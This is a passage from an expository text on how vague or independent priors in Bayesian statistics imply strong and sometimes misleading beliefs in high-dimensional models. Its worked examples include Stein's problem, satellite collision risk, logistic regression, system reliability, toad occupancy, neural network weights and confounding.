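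A Bayesian can get a similar answer with the kind of prior that Efron favoured over flat ones, a common normal distribution for all the means, here with mean 0 and an unknown variance τ². *Finite sample inference for empirical Bayesian methods* (2023) describes Efron's version of this for Stein's problem, with an improper flat prior on 1 + τ². For a given τ², the posterior for μᵢ is normal with mean sxᵢ and variance s, where s = τ²/(1 + τ²), so

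E[T | x, τ²] = s²W + ns.

The measurements have variance 1 + τ² around zero, so τ² must be roughly W/n − 1. If W/n equals 1 + τ² exactly, the formula gives nτ², which equals W − n, the unbiased estimate.

With a flat prior on τ² from zero upwards, 100 means and W = 100, the posterior mean of T is 14 with a standard deviation of 11, compared with 200 and 24 under the independent flat priors. If every mean is 1 or −1, the true value of T is 100. With W = 200, the posterior mean is then 104 with a standard deviation of 25, so the method works here even though the means look nothing like draws from a normal distribution. The mixture prior for entropy and the compound Dirichlet prior for trees work in the same way.

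The repair estimates T well for the whole list but not for every part of it. Suppose the first 50 means are 0 and the other 50 are 2 or −2, so that T = 200 and W is about 300. The posterior mean of T is about 204, which is close to the true value. But the first half of the list contributes 56 of this when it should contribute 0, and the second half contributes 148 when it should contribute 200. An analyst who cares about the two halves separately needs a separate scale for each.

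### Jeffreys's prior with many parameters

Using a formal rule to choose priors does not always avoid the problem. For normal means with known noise, Jeffreys's prior is the flat prior, so Stein's example counts against it too.

Jeffreys's rule also fails when the noise variance σ² is unknown and the analyst has two measurements of each mean. The prior is proportional to 1/σ^(n+2), and *Fiducial, confidence and objective Bayesian posterior distributions for a multidimensional parameter* (2016) points out that the posterior for the variance is inconsistent. It converges on half the true value. With 1,000 pairs of measurements and a true variance of 1, the posterior mean is about 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Each additional mean multiplies the prior by 1/σ, so the prior's pull toward small variances grows as fast as the evidence against them. A reference prior, which is proportional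 to 1/σ² here, avoids the error.

Abbott and Machta (2023), in *Far from Asymptopia*, tested Jeffreys's prior on a series of models with between 1 and 26 parameters. The models describe the fading signal from a mixture of d radioactive substances with unknown decay rates k₁, …, k_d:

y(t) = (1/d) Σ exp(−kⱼt)

The data are readings at 26 times between 1 and 5, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Only the number of rates differs between models.

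Sums of decaying exponentials look much alike, so noisy readings can determine only a few features of the curve. In a model with 26 decay rates, most ways of changing the rates together alter the predicted readings by far less than the noise. Jeffreys's prior weights each region of the parameter space by its volume, measuring distance by how much the predictions change, in standard deviations of the noise. The volume depends on the product of the widths of the range of predictions in every direction, including directions where that range is too narrow for the data to reveal anything. If one part of the model is twice as wide as another in each of 20 such directions, it gets about a million times the weight.

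Abbott and Machta's simplest example is a cone in d dimensions, with one long direction that the data can resolve and d − 1 that they cannot. Along the long direction, θ, Jeffreys's prior is proportional to θ^(d−1), the same formula as for the radius of a ball. Away from the cone's two ends, the prior moves the estimate towards the thick end by about (d−1)/x standard deviations, where x is the measurement. With 26 parameters and a measurement of 25, the shift is about one standard deviation.

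The decay model did far worse. The posterior under Jeffreys's prior fitted the data reasonably well with three rates, but with 26 rates, a million draws from the prior all gave predictions within one small area of the possible ones, and the posterior for an example data set was more than 20 standard deviations from the best fit.

Abbott and Machta also calculated two general scores, both in bits. The mutual information is the amount that an analyst with a given prior can expect the data to reveal about the parameters, where one bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. Under Jeffreys's prior with 26 rates, it was less than one bit. The other score, which they call bias pressure, takes one possible truth θ at a time:

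b(θ) = D[p(x | θ) ‖ p(x)] − I

Here I is the mutual information, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the prior's overall forecast p(x) predicts data that come from θ. A large b(θ) means the prior strongly disfavours the predictions at θ. For Jeffreys's prior with 26 rates, the worst-case bias was over 500 bits, or a factor of over 2⁵⁰⁰ in probability. An independent log-normal prior on each rate, which is a more common choice, did better, but it also got worse as the number of rates grew. In two models of enzyme reactions, the worst-case bias of Jeffreys's prior was about 14 bits with three rate constants and about 28 bits with eight.

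Jeffreys's prior would be appropriate if there were enough data to resolve every direction in parameter space. Abbott and Machta say that scientific models commonly have directions 10⁻¹⁰ times as important as the leading one. Precision improves with the square root of the number of repetitions, so resolving those directions as well as one experiment resolves the leading one would take 10²⁰ repetitions.

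Their alternative is the prior that maximises the mutual information for the amount of data the experiment will produce. Its worst-case bias is zero apart from numerical error, and beyond three rates, adding more hardly changes how much the data reveal. This prior usually consists of separate points rather than a continuous density. Many of the points lie on the edges of the model, where some rates become extreme or equal and the model reduces to a simpler one with fewer parameters. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information geometry of multiparameter models* that a prior based on volume disfavours these simpler models, because most of the volume lies far from the edges.

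The optimal prior is hard to compute, and earlier numerical work had handled at most two parameters. Quinn and colleagues propose an approximation that is easier to sample from. The analyst generates possible data sets and replaces each with the parameter values that fit it best. More fundamentally, the optimal prior depends on the planned amount of data and gives no probability to anything between its points, so it cannot describe what anyone believes about decay rates. It also suits only the planned readings. A rate that hardly affects the signal between times 1 and 5 may affect it strongly at time 0.1, and a prior that sets this rate to an extreme value could then give poor predictions.

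### Satellites on a collision course

Having many unknowns makes these errors much larger, but two are enough to cause trouble. When tracking data suggest that two objects in orbit will pass close together, an analyst estimates how far apart they will be. The standard calculation considers only the plane at right angles to their relative velocity, so the unknown is a two-dimensional offset. Its posterior is normal around the estimated offset, which Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, identifies as the posterior under a flat prior. The objects collide if the offset is shorter than their combined radius R.

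Suppose the position error has standard deviation S in both directions and the best estimate is a head-on collision. The computed probability of collision is then

1 − exp(−R²/2S²).

With a combined radius of 10 m and a position error S of 100 m, the computed collision probability is about 0.005. With a position error of 1,000 m, it is about 0.00005, so making the tracking data ten times worse cuts the computed risk by a factor of 100. Aerospace researchers call this probability dilution. It happens because the collision zone is a disc of fixed area, while the posterior spreads over an area that grows as S². Under the flat prior, the density of the miss distance r is proportional to r, which is the r^(p−1) formula with p = 2, so very short distances start with very little weight.

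Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019) point out in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that when the position error is ten times the satellites' combined radius, the analyst will compute at least a 99.5% probability of safety whatever the tracking data are, even if the satellites are about to collide. Errors of this relative size are normal. Position errors are usually hundreds of metres, and can reach kilometres when the pass is more than a week away.

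Operators know that the probabilities are small, so they set low alarm thresholds. A team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center treats any pass with a computed probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold would catch a real head-on collision 91.2% of the time when the position error is ten times the combined radius, 64.8% when it is twenty times, and never when it is more than about 34 times. For a combined radius of 10 m, the alarm therefore cannot sound until the position error falls below about 340 m.

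A Bayesian can defend the figure of 0.00005. If the true offsets of passing objects are spread evenly over many square kilometres, then about one in 20,000 passes with a head-on estimate and a 1,000 m error will end in a collision. Worse tracking lowers the computed risk for passes that look head-on and raises it for passes that look like comfortable misses, so the expected number of collisions over all passes stays the same. On this view the posterior is correct, and the mistake is to read a low number as evidence from the tracking data that the satellites are safe. Balch and colleagues, however, want a method that will rarely declare a pass safe when the two objects are on a collision course. Neither the posterior nor a fixed threshold provides that.

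### The false confidence theorem and the replies

Balch and colleagues trace the satellite problem to a general theorem. It applies to any method that summarises the data as a probability distribution over the parameters with a bounded density, so it covers most Bayesian posteriors. For any true value θ, any small α and any probability p below 1, there is a false claim about θ to which the method will assign a probability of at least 1 − α in at least a fraction p of repetitions of the data collection.

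Suppose a mean is really 3, and an analyst with a flat prior measures it once, with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior density never exceeds 0.4, so the interval from 2.9875 to 3.0125 gets at most 1% of the probability, wherever the measurement falls. The false claim that the mean lies outside this interval therefore always has a posterior probability of at least 99%. More data make the posterior narrower, but the same thing happens with a small enough interval around the true mean.

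Put like this, the theorem sounds less alarming, because nobody could choose that interval without already knowing the answer, and it is reasonable to doubt that a mean lies within 0.0125 of some particular number. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, note that the proof depends on building a neighbourhood around the true value. *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* calls the theorem only an existence result because it does not identify which claims are affected. Balch and colleagues accept that users have to check case by case whether the affected claims matter in practice. They matter for satellites because the tiny region represents a collision, which the analyst cares about before seeing any data.

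Balch and colleagues drop the requirement that belief in a collision and belief in a miss add up to 1. They adopt a criterion from Martin and Liu, under which a false claim may receive a belief of 1 − α or more in at most a fraction α of repetitions. Ordinary confidence regions meet this criterion. An operator can draw an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position, extending four standard deviations in each direction, and manoeuvre whenever the two ellipsoids overlap, after allowing for the satellites' size. If the errors are normal and unbiased, this caps the collision rate at 0.227%. However, the rule produces many alarms. With position errors of 1,000 m, each ellipsoid extends 4 km from its centre, and nearly all the passes that trigger the rule would have been misses. Balch and colleagues recommend collecting more tracking data in the days before the pass, so that the ellipsoids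 shrink before the operator has to decide.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, objected in defense of confidence distributions. A confidence distribution looks like a posterior, but statisticians construct it so that its intervals contain the truth at the stated rate. Its advocates prefer to build one directly for the quantity of interest, here the miss distance. *An imprecise-probabilistic characterization of frequentist statistical inference* (2021) quotes an earlier warning from Schweder and Hjort that joint confidence distributions for several parameters "might easily lead the statistician astray". In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson maintained that the theorem also covers the confidence distribution for the satellites. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that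 it does not, because the theorem assumes a bounded density and this confidence distribution has a lump of confidence at a distance of exactly zero. The confidence distribution for the sum of squares in Stein's example also has a lump at zero. The paper adds a "null belief theorem" against belief functions that meet the Martin–Liu criterion.

The mathematics in the 2023 paper seems right, but the lump of confidence at zero distance needs careful interpretation. If the estimated miss distance and the position error are both 1,000 m, the confidence at zero distance is exp(−1/2), or 61%, while the posterior probability of a collision under the flat prior is 0.003%. The 61% is the share of truly head-on passes that would produce an estimate at least that far off centre, not the chance that the satellites will collide. Because that share is so large, the tracking data provide almost no evidence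 against a collision. The 0.003% is the share of passes with this estimate and error that would end in a collision if the true offsets were spread evenly over the plane.

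## Products, chains and probabilities pushed to extremes

Averaging many vague unknowns, like the bicycle shares of the ten towns, gives a result near the middle of the range. Many models instead add up the effects of many predictors and convert the total into a probability, or multiply the probabilities that each part of a machine will work. Vague priors on the inputs can then imply that the result is almost certainly close to 0 or 1.

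### Logistic regression with a hundred predictors

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will recover. The analyst multiplies each predictor by a coefficient, adds up the results to get η, the linear predictor, and converts η into a probability:

P(recovery) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η)), where η = β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

The probability of recovery is 0.5 when η is 0, 0.88 when η is 2, and 0.12 when η is −2. The curve flattens further out, so η values of 7 and 70 both mean near-certain recovery.

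Suppose the analyst standardises 100 predictors, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across patients, and gives every coefficient an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical patient's squared predictor values add up to about 100, so η has a variance of about 100 and a standard deviation of about 10. It falls between −2 and 2 only 16% of the time. The other 84% of the time, the model predicts a probability of recovery below 0.12 or above 0.88.

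| Predictors | Standard deviation of η | Chance of a probability below 0.12 or above 0.88 | Chance of a probability below 0.001 or above 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | almost none |
| 10 | 3.2 | 53% | 3% |
| 100 | 10 | 84% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 95% | 83% |

The prior is symmetric, so the expected probability of recovery is still one half. The analyst has no idea whether the patient will recover, but is fairly sure that the predictors settle the matter. (In linear regression, the same growth in variance implies that the predictors explain nearly all the variation in the outcome.)

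Under this belief, if one typical patient recovers, the predicted probability that a second patient with the same predictor values will recover jumps from 50% to 92%. Under a uniform prior on the probability, it would rise to 67%. More patients do not necessarily help. If there are fewer patients than predictors, then barring exact coincidences, some set of coefficients classifies every patient correctly, and multiplying all those coefficients by ten fits the data even better. The likelihood then doesn't limit how close the predicted probabilities can get to 0 or 1, so any limit has to come from the prior.

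*A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009) notes that adding 5 to η raises a probability of 0.01 to about one half, or a probability of one half to about 0.99. A change in one input rarely moves a probability from 0.01 to 0.99, which takes a change of about 10 in η, so the paper recommends a prior that makes changes that large unlikely. Under the prior with 100 standard normal coefficients, two patients picked at random differ by more than 10 in η about half the time.

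The problem also arises with few predictors if each prior is wide enough. Newman, Villa and King (2025), in *Logistic regression models*, describe the implied prior on the probability as bathtub-shaped, with most of its mass near 0 and 1. They cite the normal priors with standard deviation 25 that Seaman and colleagues used. With that prior on the intercept alone, there is a 78% chance that the probability is below 0.001 or above 0.999. An analyst who considers the logistic scale can see that 25 is too wide, but a standard deviation of 1 looks sensible for any one coefficient and causes trouble only when there are many coefficients.

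The effect also builds up too gradually to notice. *To select or not to select* (Riha, Lindgren and colleagues, 2026) considers an analyst who adds predictors one at a time. Adding a predictor to a model with d of them changes the implied prior on η by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 1/(4d²), which is 0.000025 when d is 100. The variance of η grows without limit as predictors are added, even though the divergences from infinitely many such steps add up to a finite total.

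### Scaling the coefficients

The simplest fix is to divide each coefficient's prior standard deviation by √p, which keeps the standard deviation of η at 1 for any number of predictors. With 100 predictors, each coefficient's prior standard deviation becomes 0.1. The predicted probability then has a 95% chance of lying between 0.12 and 0.88.

Newman and colleagues choose the scale so that the implied prior on the probability is roughly uniform. If the probability is uniform, η has variance π²/3. They divide this variance equally among the p slopes and the intercept, so each coefficient has a prior variance of π²/(3(p + 1)). With 100 predictors, each coefficient's prior standard deviation is 0.18. The probability then has a 27% chance of falling below 0.12 or above 0.88, close to the 24% under an exactly uniform prior.

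This repair also implies strong beliefs. The intercept determines the probability for a patient who is average on every predictor, and with 100 predictors its prior puts that probability between 0.41 and 0.59 with 95% confidence. If the outcome actually occurs in 1% of such patients, the intercept is about 25 prior standard deviations from zero. Newman and colleagues therefore also offer a version in which the intercept has a separate prior that does not narrow as predictors are added. The slope priors still narrow, so a dominant predictor's coefficient of 2 would be 11 prior standard deviations from zero, and the analyst has nearly ruled out that a single measurement matters a great deal.

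A more flexible prior puts a distribution on the total variance and lets the predictors share it unequally, much as the compound Dirichlet prior divides the length of an evolutionary tree among its branches. Riha and colleagues show that if the shares add up to 1, the variance of η does not depend on the number of predictors. They call a sequence of priors predictively consistent when this variance stays bounded and converges as the model grows. But some coefficients should not share the total variance. In a randomised trial, recording more facts about the patients should not lead us to expect a smaller treatment effect, so Riha and colleagues adapt the prior so that the treatment coefficient has its own prior.

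Riha and colleagues also question a common reason for dropping predictors, which is that large models fit the existing data well but predict new data badly. In their simulations with linear, logistic and nonlinear models, large models with predictively consistent priors usually predicted new data at least as well as smaller models picked by a selection procedure, and when they did worse, the loss was usually negligible. If dropping predictors improves the predictions, they suggest revisiting the prior, because it may put too much probability on absurd predictions. The evidence comes from simulated data and mostly from models that add up separate effects, so it may not apply to every kind of model.

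### Ten components in a chain

A series system works only when all its components work. If the components fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of the component reliabilities, as Botts (2024) explains in *Bayesian Statistics*, a review for reliability engineers. Botts recommends a uniform prior for someone who knows nothing about the reliability of a single system.

If an engineer applies that advice separately to ten components in series, each component's reliability has a prior mean of 1/2, so the system's reliability has a prior mean of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. The median is lower, about 1/16,000. The prior probability that the system's reliability exceeds one half is about 4 in a billion. This is because, if a component's reliability θ is uniform, −log θ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the sum of ten such quantities has a gamma distribution with mean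 10. The system's reliability exceeds one half only if that sum is below log 2, or about 0.69.

Jeffreys's prior leaves the system's expected reliability unchanged, since it also gives each component an expected reliability of one half. Dropping independence has a much larger effect. If all ten components come from the same production line and share one unknown reliability with a uniform prior, the system's expected reliability is 1/11, and the chance that it works more than half the time is 7%.

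Redundant components have the opposite effect. If the system works as long as any one of ten components works, the same uniform priors imply an expected failure probability of 1/1024, and the chance that the system fails more than half the time is 4 in a billion. An engineer who knows nothing about ten backup devices is then almost certain that the system is fairly safe. Overestimating reliability in this way is more dangerous than underestimating it, because people may well rely on backups that are predicted to work but are unlikely to launch a rocket that is predicted to fail.

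In practice, analysts seldom start from complete ignorance, but small differences between component priors still matter a great deal. Botts lists three beta priors from published reliability studies, with means of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.98. If an engineer used the same prior for each of ten components in series, the expected system reliability would be 0.06, 0.35 or 0.83, respectively.

An engineer can also choose a prior for the system's reliability and work backwards to the component priors. *The negative log-gamma prior distribution for Bayesian assessment of system reliability* describes a family of component priors that give exactly the chosen system prior. For ten components in series and a uniform prior on the system, each component's reliability must have a mean of 0.93 and about a 66% chance of exceeding 0.99. So if the component priors are independent, an engineer who wants to be vague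 about the system must be confident in its components.

Whether a prior should be vague about the components or about the whole system depends on which is less well known. Nuclear engineers have long records on individual valves and pumps, so they usually build their priors from the components upwards. For launch vehicles, the failure rate of new rockets is often easier to estimate than that of a particular part.

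In *Bayesian Prior Distributions for Systems with Exponential Failure-time Data*, Fertig (1972) proved that for series systems with no previous data, no subsystem priors chosen independently of the current data can reproduce the best unbiased confidence bounds available from classical methods.

### When component tests and system tests disagree

Suppose the ten-component system now passes ten tests in a row. An engineer who put independent uniform priors on the components' reliabilities would give it a probability of (11/12)¹⁰, or 42%, of passing the next test. An engineer who put a uniform prior on the system's reliability would give it 11/12, or 92%. Both could describe their priors as uninformative, but the first engineer would need to see 94 successes in a row before the probability reached 90%, and the second would need only 8.

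Testing the whole system is expensive, so engineers usually want to combine a few system tests with many component tests. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) does this for a three-component series system with ten system tests and 20 component tests. The implied prior on the system's reliability has an awkward formula, and Botts notes that engineers often replace it with a simpler one. He instead recommends an exact method in which the engineer draws component reliabilities from their distributions, multiplies them, simulates the system tests, and keeps the draws whose simulated results match the real ones. This works well when the prior and the tests roughly agree. With ten components, uniform priors and ten successful system tests, only about one draw in 26 billion would match, which makes the method useless in practice. The lack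 of matches would still show the engineer that the prior made the observed results extremely unlikely.

The two kinds of test also seem to conflict when there are failures. In *The failure of Bayes system reliability inference* (1996), Philipson argued that Bayesian analyses of the same test data at different levels of a system generally give inconsistent results, and that this matters for estimates of the hazards from space and missile launches. In *The "Bayesian Anomaly" and Its Practical Mitigation* (2008), he proposed a procedure to make the means and variances at two levels agree, but acknowledged that it does not entirely remove the problem.

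For example, suppose the ten-component system fails in five of ten launches, each time because of one component, and the engineer again starts with uniform priors on the components. If the engineer knows only that five launches failed, the posterior mean of the system's reliability is 16%. The mean is 26% if the engineer also knows that a different component failed each time, and 23% if the engineer knows that the same component failed each time.

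Philipson saw the inconsistency as a fundamental breakdown of the usual Bayesian method and rejected the explanation that it is just a modelling error. In this example, at least, the different answers do not contradict each other, because a record of which component failed has more information than a count of failed launches. With one joint prior and one set of data, Bayes' theorem gives one posterior. If all ten launches had succeeded, the component records would have added nothing and the answers would have been identical. The more serious problem is that all three estimates are about half the observed success rate or less, because they start from a prior under which the system was expected to fail nearly every time.

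Conflict can also come from the model. Suppose each component has passed all 100 of its separate tests, which implies a system reliability of about 91%, and the assembled system then fails five tests out of ten. The fault may lie in the wiring between the components, but a series model has no parameter for the wiring, so the engineer can only conclude that some components are worse than their tests suggested. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) uses a set of priors and reports the range of answers they give. The range widens when the prior and the data disagree, so the engineer can at least see that something is wrong, though not whether the prior or the model is at fault.

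### Counting toads and foxes

*Consequences of Lack of Parameterization Invariance of Non-informative Bayesian Analysis* (Lele, 2020) shows that a saturating function can distort the results of a model with only two parameters. Observers looked for American toads at 27 sites, visiting each three times, and found them at 10. Toads are easy to miss, so some of the other 17 probably had them too. The model has one probability that a site is occupied and another that a visit to an occupied site detects toads.

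Lele analysed the data twice, first with uniform priors on the two probabilities and then with normal priors (variance 1000) on their log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression works. Ecologists commonly use both kinds of prior and describe both as non-informative. With the uniform priors, a site where nobody saw a toad had a 0.296 probability of being occupied, and the estimated share of occupied sites was 0.56. With the normal priors, the probability was 0.672 and the share was 0.79. The maximum likelihood estimate of the share was 0.55.

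A standard deviation of √1000, or about 32, gives each probability the same implied prior as 1,000 standard normal coefficients, with an 83% chance of being below 0.001 or above 0.999. The observers saw toads at 10 sites, so occupancy cannot be close to zero, but it could be close to one if toads are nearly everywhere and each visit often misses them. As the log-odds of occupancy increase, the probability gets so close to one that the predictions stop changing, so the likelihood levels off, as it does for very long branches in evolutionary trees. A wider prior therefore gives this flat region more posterior probability. If the analyst kept increasing the variance to sound less committed, the posterior probability that toads live at every site would keep rising.

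More data can correct this if each site is visited enough times. In *Is non-informative Bayesian analysis appropriate for wildlife management* (2015), an earlier version of the study, Lele simulated 100 sites with 20 visits each, and the two analyses nearly agreed. When he simulated 50 or 100 sites with only two visits each, the biases shrank somewhat but persisted. Repeated visits to the same site help distinguish rare toads from toads that are hard to see, but additional sites do little to help.

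Lele's other case is the San Joaquin kit fox, with population estimates from 1983 to 1995. In his model, the population's yearly growth slows as numbers rise, and ecologists can write this in two equivalent ways:

log Nₜ₊₁ − log Nₜ = a − bNₜ = a(1 − Nₜ/K), where K = a/b

Here N is the number of foxes and K is the carrying capacity, the number at which growth stops. Lele used a uniform prior between 0 and 1 for b in one analysis and a gamma prior for K in the other. The two analyses gave considerably different estimates of K and forecasts of how low the population might fall. The uniform prior on b strongly favors low values of K. If a is 1, it gives only a 1% chance that K exceeds 100 foxes.

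The fox comparison is less convincing than the toad one, because the prior on K was hardly vague. Lele gives it as Gamma(100,100). If the first number is the shape parameter, as is usual, the prior confines K to within about 20% of its mean. Lele also tried a uniform prior on K and found the results very sensitive to its upper limit.

Lele concludes that non-informative priors can lead to strikingly different management decisions. The study compares estimates and forecasts, not wildlife managers' actual decisions, but occupancy figures of 56% and 79% could lead to different choices about protecting a species. He imagines a manager testifying in court while the opposing lawyer presents an equally "non-informative" analysis that gives a different answer.

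### Neural networks with random weights

A neural network passes its inputs through several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. In a Bayesian neural network the weights have a prior, and for years the standard choice was an independent normal distribution for every weight. Nobody has opinions about individual weights, so the functions this prior implies matter far more than the weights.

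Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, drew all the weights of ResNet-20, an image classification network, from standard normal distributions. They then applied the random network to the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each random network gave high probability to the same few classes for every image, but those classes varied from network to network. The predictions averaged over 100 networks were therefore close to uniform, which would hide this concentration from an analyst who checked only the average.

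A likely reason is the network's last layer, which computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of 64 features and then converts the ten scores into probabilities with a function that saturates like the logistic curve. If the features are about 1 in size and the weights are standard normal, each score has a standard deviation of about 8, so the highest score usually takes most of the probability. The features are also never negative, so a class whose weights happen to be mostly positive gets a high score for nearly every image.

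Wenzel and colleagues tried to explain why Bayesian networks predicted worse than networks trained in the ordinary way. A "cold posterior", which treats the data as if each image had appeared many times, improved the predictions. With ResNet-20, both the accuracy and the quality of the predicted probabilities improved significantly once each image counted more than ten times. A correct prior and model should not need this, so they suspected the prior. The effect grew stronger in larger networks, as one would expect if the problem came from combining many independent priors. But changing the variance of the normal prior did not remove the effect, and they concluded that the prior might not be the only cause.

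Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, found that the weights of networks after ordinary training did not look like independent normal draws. In fully connected networks, where every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, the weights had heavier tails. In image networks, neighbouring weights were strongly correlated. Priors with these features reduced the cold-posterior effect in fully connected networks but slightly increased it in ResNets. So a prior that matches trained weights better does not necessarily imply better beliefs about functions.

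### Why a preference for simple functions can help

An analyst who tries to avoid all such implied beliefs by treating every possible function as equally likely cannot use observed cases to predict new ones. Suppose a system has seven switches, and the analyst wants to learn which of the 128 possible settings turn on a light. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions from settings to outcomes. If they are all equally likely, the outcomes for different settings are independent, so an analyst who has seen the outcomes for 127 settings still gives the last one a 50% chance of turning on the light.

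The simplest possible network instead gives each switch a weight with an independent standard normal prior, and predicts that the light is on if the weights of the switches that are on add up to more than zero. The light stays off in every setting if all seven weights are negative, which has a prior probability of 1/128. Under the equal prior on functions, this probability was 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹, so the independent weights very strongly favor this very simple function.

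The preference makes learning possible. If the analyst turns on each switch by itself and the light stays off all seven times, every weight must be negative, and the network predicts the other 121 settings with certainty. Those predictions are correct if the model is right. But if the light comes on when two particular switches are on together, no choice of weights can produce that function, and the network's prediction for that setting is wrong despite its certainty.

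A larger network can represent every function of seven switches, but its prior can still make simple functions more likely while allowing the data to favour complicated ones. In a 2025 analysis of why deep networks predict new data well, Wilson recommends a flexible model with "a soft preference for simpler solutions". Riha and colleagues cite this advice and see it as close to their own requirement that a large model's prior should keep most of its mass near simpler models. The analyst can also put the prior on functions directly. With a Gaussian process, for example, the analyst specifies how strongly the function's values at any two inputs are related, instead of choosing priors for individual weights.

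An implied belief can be simple without being useful. Wenzel and colleagues' random networks also compute very simple functions, since each gives nearly the same answer for every image. That would be a reasonable starting point if almost all the images belonged to one or two classes, but CIFAR-10 images are divided equally among ten.

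## Independent priors on separate parts of a model

Independent priors can also make an analyst nearly certain that two parts of a model are unrelated. In medical research, one part may describe how patients' characteristics affect their recovery, and another how the same characteristics affect the treatment they receive. Analysts who know of no particular connection between the two parts usually give them independent priors. When there are many characteristics, these priors almost rule out any overall connection, even though researchers record the characteristics mainly because they suspect there is one.

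### Confounding and selection bias

Li, Ding and Mealli (2022), in *Bayesian Causal Inference*, point out that a helpful treatment can look harmful if sicker patients are more likely to get it. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of a disease, half have a mild form, and a drug raises every patient's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points.

| Form of disease | Recover with the drug | Recover without it | Share who get the drug |
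|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40% | 30% | 80% |
| Mild | 90% | 80% | 20% |

Of the treated patients, 80% are severe cases and 50% recover. Of the untreated patients, 20% are severe cases and 70% recover. In a direct comparison of the two groups, the drug appears to lower the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points.

Severity is a confounder here because it is related to both the treatment and the outcome. It causes selection bias, the difference between the average outcome of the people who got a treatment and the average if everyone had got it. If everyone took the drug, 65% would recover, so the selection bias among the treated is −15 points. If nobody took it, 55% would recover, so the bias among the untreated is +15 points. The direct comparison is therefore wrong by 30 points.

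An analyst who knows that severity is the only confounder can compare treated and untreated patients separately among severe and mild cases, and will find the 10-point benefit in both groups. But a hospital may record hundreds of characteristics, and then no two patients match on all of them. The analyst therefore needs an outcome model, which predicts recovery from the characteristics and the treatment. The analyst could also fit a treatment model, which predicts who gets the drug. This is optional under the common assumption that the hospital has recorded every confounder and the two models have independent priors. The treatment model then does not affect the posterior for the outcome model, and statisticians call the treatment mechanism ignorable.

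### Two random directions are nearly perpendicular

Let β be the list of P coefficients that describe how each characteristic affects the outcome, and φ the list that describes how each affects the treatment. Their inner product is

β·φ = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + β_Pφ_P

The inner product of the two lists is large and positive if the characteristics that make treatment more likely also tend to improve the outcome, and large and negative if they tend to worsen it. The cosine of the angle between the lists is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths.

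Suppose all the coefficients have independent standard normal priors. Each product βⱼφⱼ has mean 0 and variance 1, so the inner product has a standard deviation of √P. Each list has a length of about √P, as with the regression coefficients in the thin shell. The cosine therefore typically has a magnitude of about √P/(√P × √P), or 1/√P.

The expected square of the cosine of the angle between β and φ is exactly 1/P. If we rotate the space so that φ points along the first axis and divide β by its length, the cosine is β's first coordinate. The squares of β's P coordinates then add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square has an expected value of 1/P.

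In two dimensions, every angle between the two lists of coefficients is equally likely. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle is typically about 0.03 in magnitude, and the angle has a 95% chance of lying between 86.4 and 93.6 degrees. Scaling the coefficients kept predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1 in logistic regression, but it does not help here because it changes only the lengths of the lists, not the angle between them.

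Even unrelated real lists can line up far more than this. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2014), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, picked two pictures at random from Matlab's sample images. One showed a simulated jet of fluid in space and the other a human spine. They added noise to the 110,100 pixels of one picture and tried to estimate the sum of its true pixel values, weighted by the other picture's pixels.

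Applying the weights directly to the noisy pixels gave a typical error of 1.04 in the weighted sum. A Bayesian estimate with independent normal priors on the pixels produced a much cleaner picture, but its typical error in the weighted sum was 19.01, nearly all of it bias. The prior pulled every pixel about a third of the way towards the average brightness, and the resulting errors cancel in the weighted sum only if the two pictures are nearly perpendicular. For 110,100 independent pixels, the cosine of the angle between them should be about 0.003, but the size of the bias implies that it was about 0.12. Each picture has large light and dark areas, and two such patterns can easily overlap by chance.

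### The implied prior on selection bias

Linero (2021), in *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior*, worked out what the near-right angle implies about selection bias. In one of his models, a patient with characteristics X receives a dose A and has an outcome Y:

A = X·φ + noise
Y = X·β + γA + noise

The analyst wants to know γ, the effect of one unit of the dose. Suppose the characteristics are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in the dose has variance σ². Patients who receive dose a then have average characteristics of aφ/(σ² + φ·φ) instead of 0. Multiplying these by β gives the selection bias at that dose:

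Δ(a) = a(β·φ) / (σ² + φ·φ)

If the coefficients in β and φ have prior standard deviations τ_β and τ_φ, the inner product in the numerator has standard deviation τ_βτ_φ√P. When P is large, the denominator is close to Pτ_φ², so the ratio is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance c/P, where c = a²τ_β²/τ_φ². Linero proves this for many kinds of correlated characteristics too, with a different c.

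This belief gets stronger as the number of characteristics grows. If both lists are scaled to have a length of about 1 and σ² is 1, the characteristics explain half the variation in the dose. The selection bias for one unit of the dose would then be 0.5 if β and φ were identical. With 1,000 characteristics, the implied prior on the selection bias has a standard deviation of 0.016, which puts 0.5 about 32 standard deviations from zero. With ten characteristics, the standard deviation would be about 0.16.

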